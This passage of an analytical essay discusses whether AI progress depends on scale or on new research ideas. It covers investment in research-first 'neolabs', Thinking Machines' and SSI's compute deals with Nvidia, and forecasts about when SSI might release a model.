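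The table also makes the split between scale and methods look cleaner than it is. Labs moved much of their compute into reinforcement learning, and Sutskever told Patel that he wouldn't call this scaling and would ask whether it was the most productive use of the compute. The companies' own accounts don't settle the matter either. Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon partly to compute, while GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute. Transformer attributes that pause in scaling partly to the time it takes to build data centres. Astra then had both a larger training run and another year of better methods.

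A lab could separate the effect of scale from the effect of its methods by training last year's recipe with this year's compute, and this year's recipe with last year's compute. But that would compare scale only with methods the lab already has. The critics are talking about ideas nobody has tried, and results from existing recipes can't show what those ideas would have achieved.

Sutskever's forecasts deserve the same caution as those of the people who run the big labs. He had earlier told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* replied that it was premature to declare model scaling dead, and that industry leaders' changes of mind were a reason not to trust their predictions.

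### Companies that put research first

If the labs are neglecting good ideas, a company that pursues one should eventually beat them. Investors have put a lot of money into that possibility. The venture firm Leonis Capital counts $94.3 billion invested since 2024 in 119 "neolabs", companies that put research before products, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). These include developers of robots and scientific tools as well as language models. Most have no revenue, and some have no product.

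Even if the big labs invest too little in new ideas, investors are funding some of those ideas at neolabs. Leonis Capital thinks one reason is that an AI breakthrough can reach paying customers within months, whereas other advanced technology often takes a decade. It also compares neolabs to biotechnology firms, which raise money for years of research before they can sell anything. But a biotechnology firm has to pass a series of clinical trials, and investors use the results to decide whether to continue. Neolabs have no such trials, so investors judge them by their founders, who agrees to join and how keen other investors are. The size of the investment is therefore weak evidence that the ideas are good.

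According to a report on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page in early December, Discovery Loop, founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people. The company is too new to have a track record. Thinking Machines, run by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised $2 billion before it had released anything. In March 2026 it agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, an amount only the largest labs had approached (Axios, *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*, 2026).

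SSI has made a similar deal. In July 2026 Nvidia announced that it was investing in SSI and giving it access to chips that would increase its compute about tenfold. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's future hardware, which might help SSI if its method is poorly suited to today's chips.

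"We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. This fits his earlier remark to Patel that a company can find an idea with modest compute but needs much more to build the best system with it. Nvidia's decision to invest after a rare look at SSI's research is mildly encouraging. But Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicts that SSI will pay back the investment by buying them.

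In August, Globes reported that the investor Gavin Baker expected SSI to launch its first model within days, but no launch followed. Experts speculated that the model could update its own parameters as it processed text, whereas an ordinary model stops learning when its training ends. Globes suggested that if such a model worked, the big labs might need fewer chips and would lose some of the advantage of scale.

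By autumn 2026, more than two years after its founding, SSI had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. It had raised about $8 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. FutureSearch gives SSI an 8 per cent chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026 and a 42 per cent chance of having shown nothing by the end of 2028. But it considers SSI the most credible challenger to the frontier labs among the neolabs, and expects it to have a frontier-class model around April 2031.
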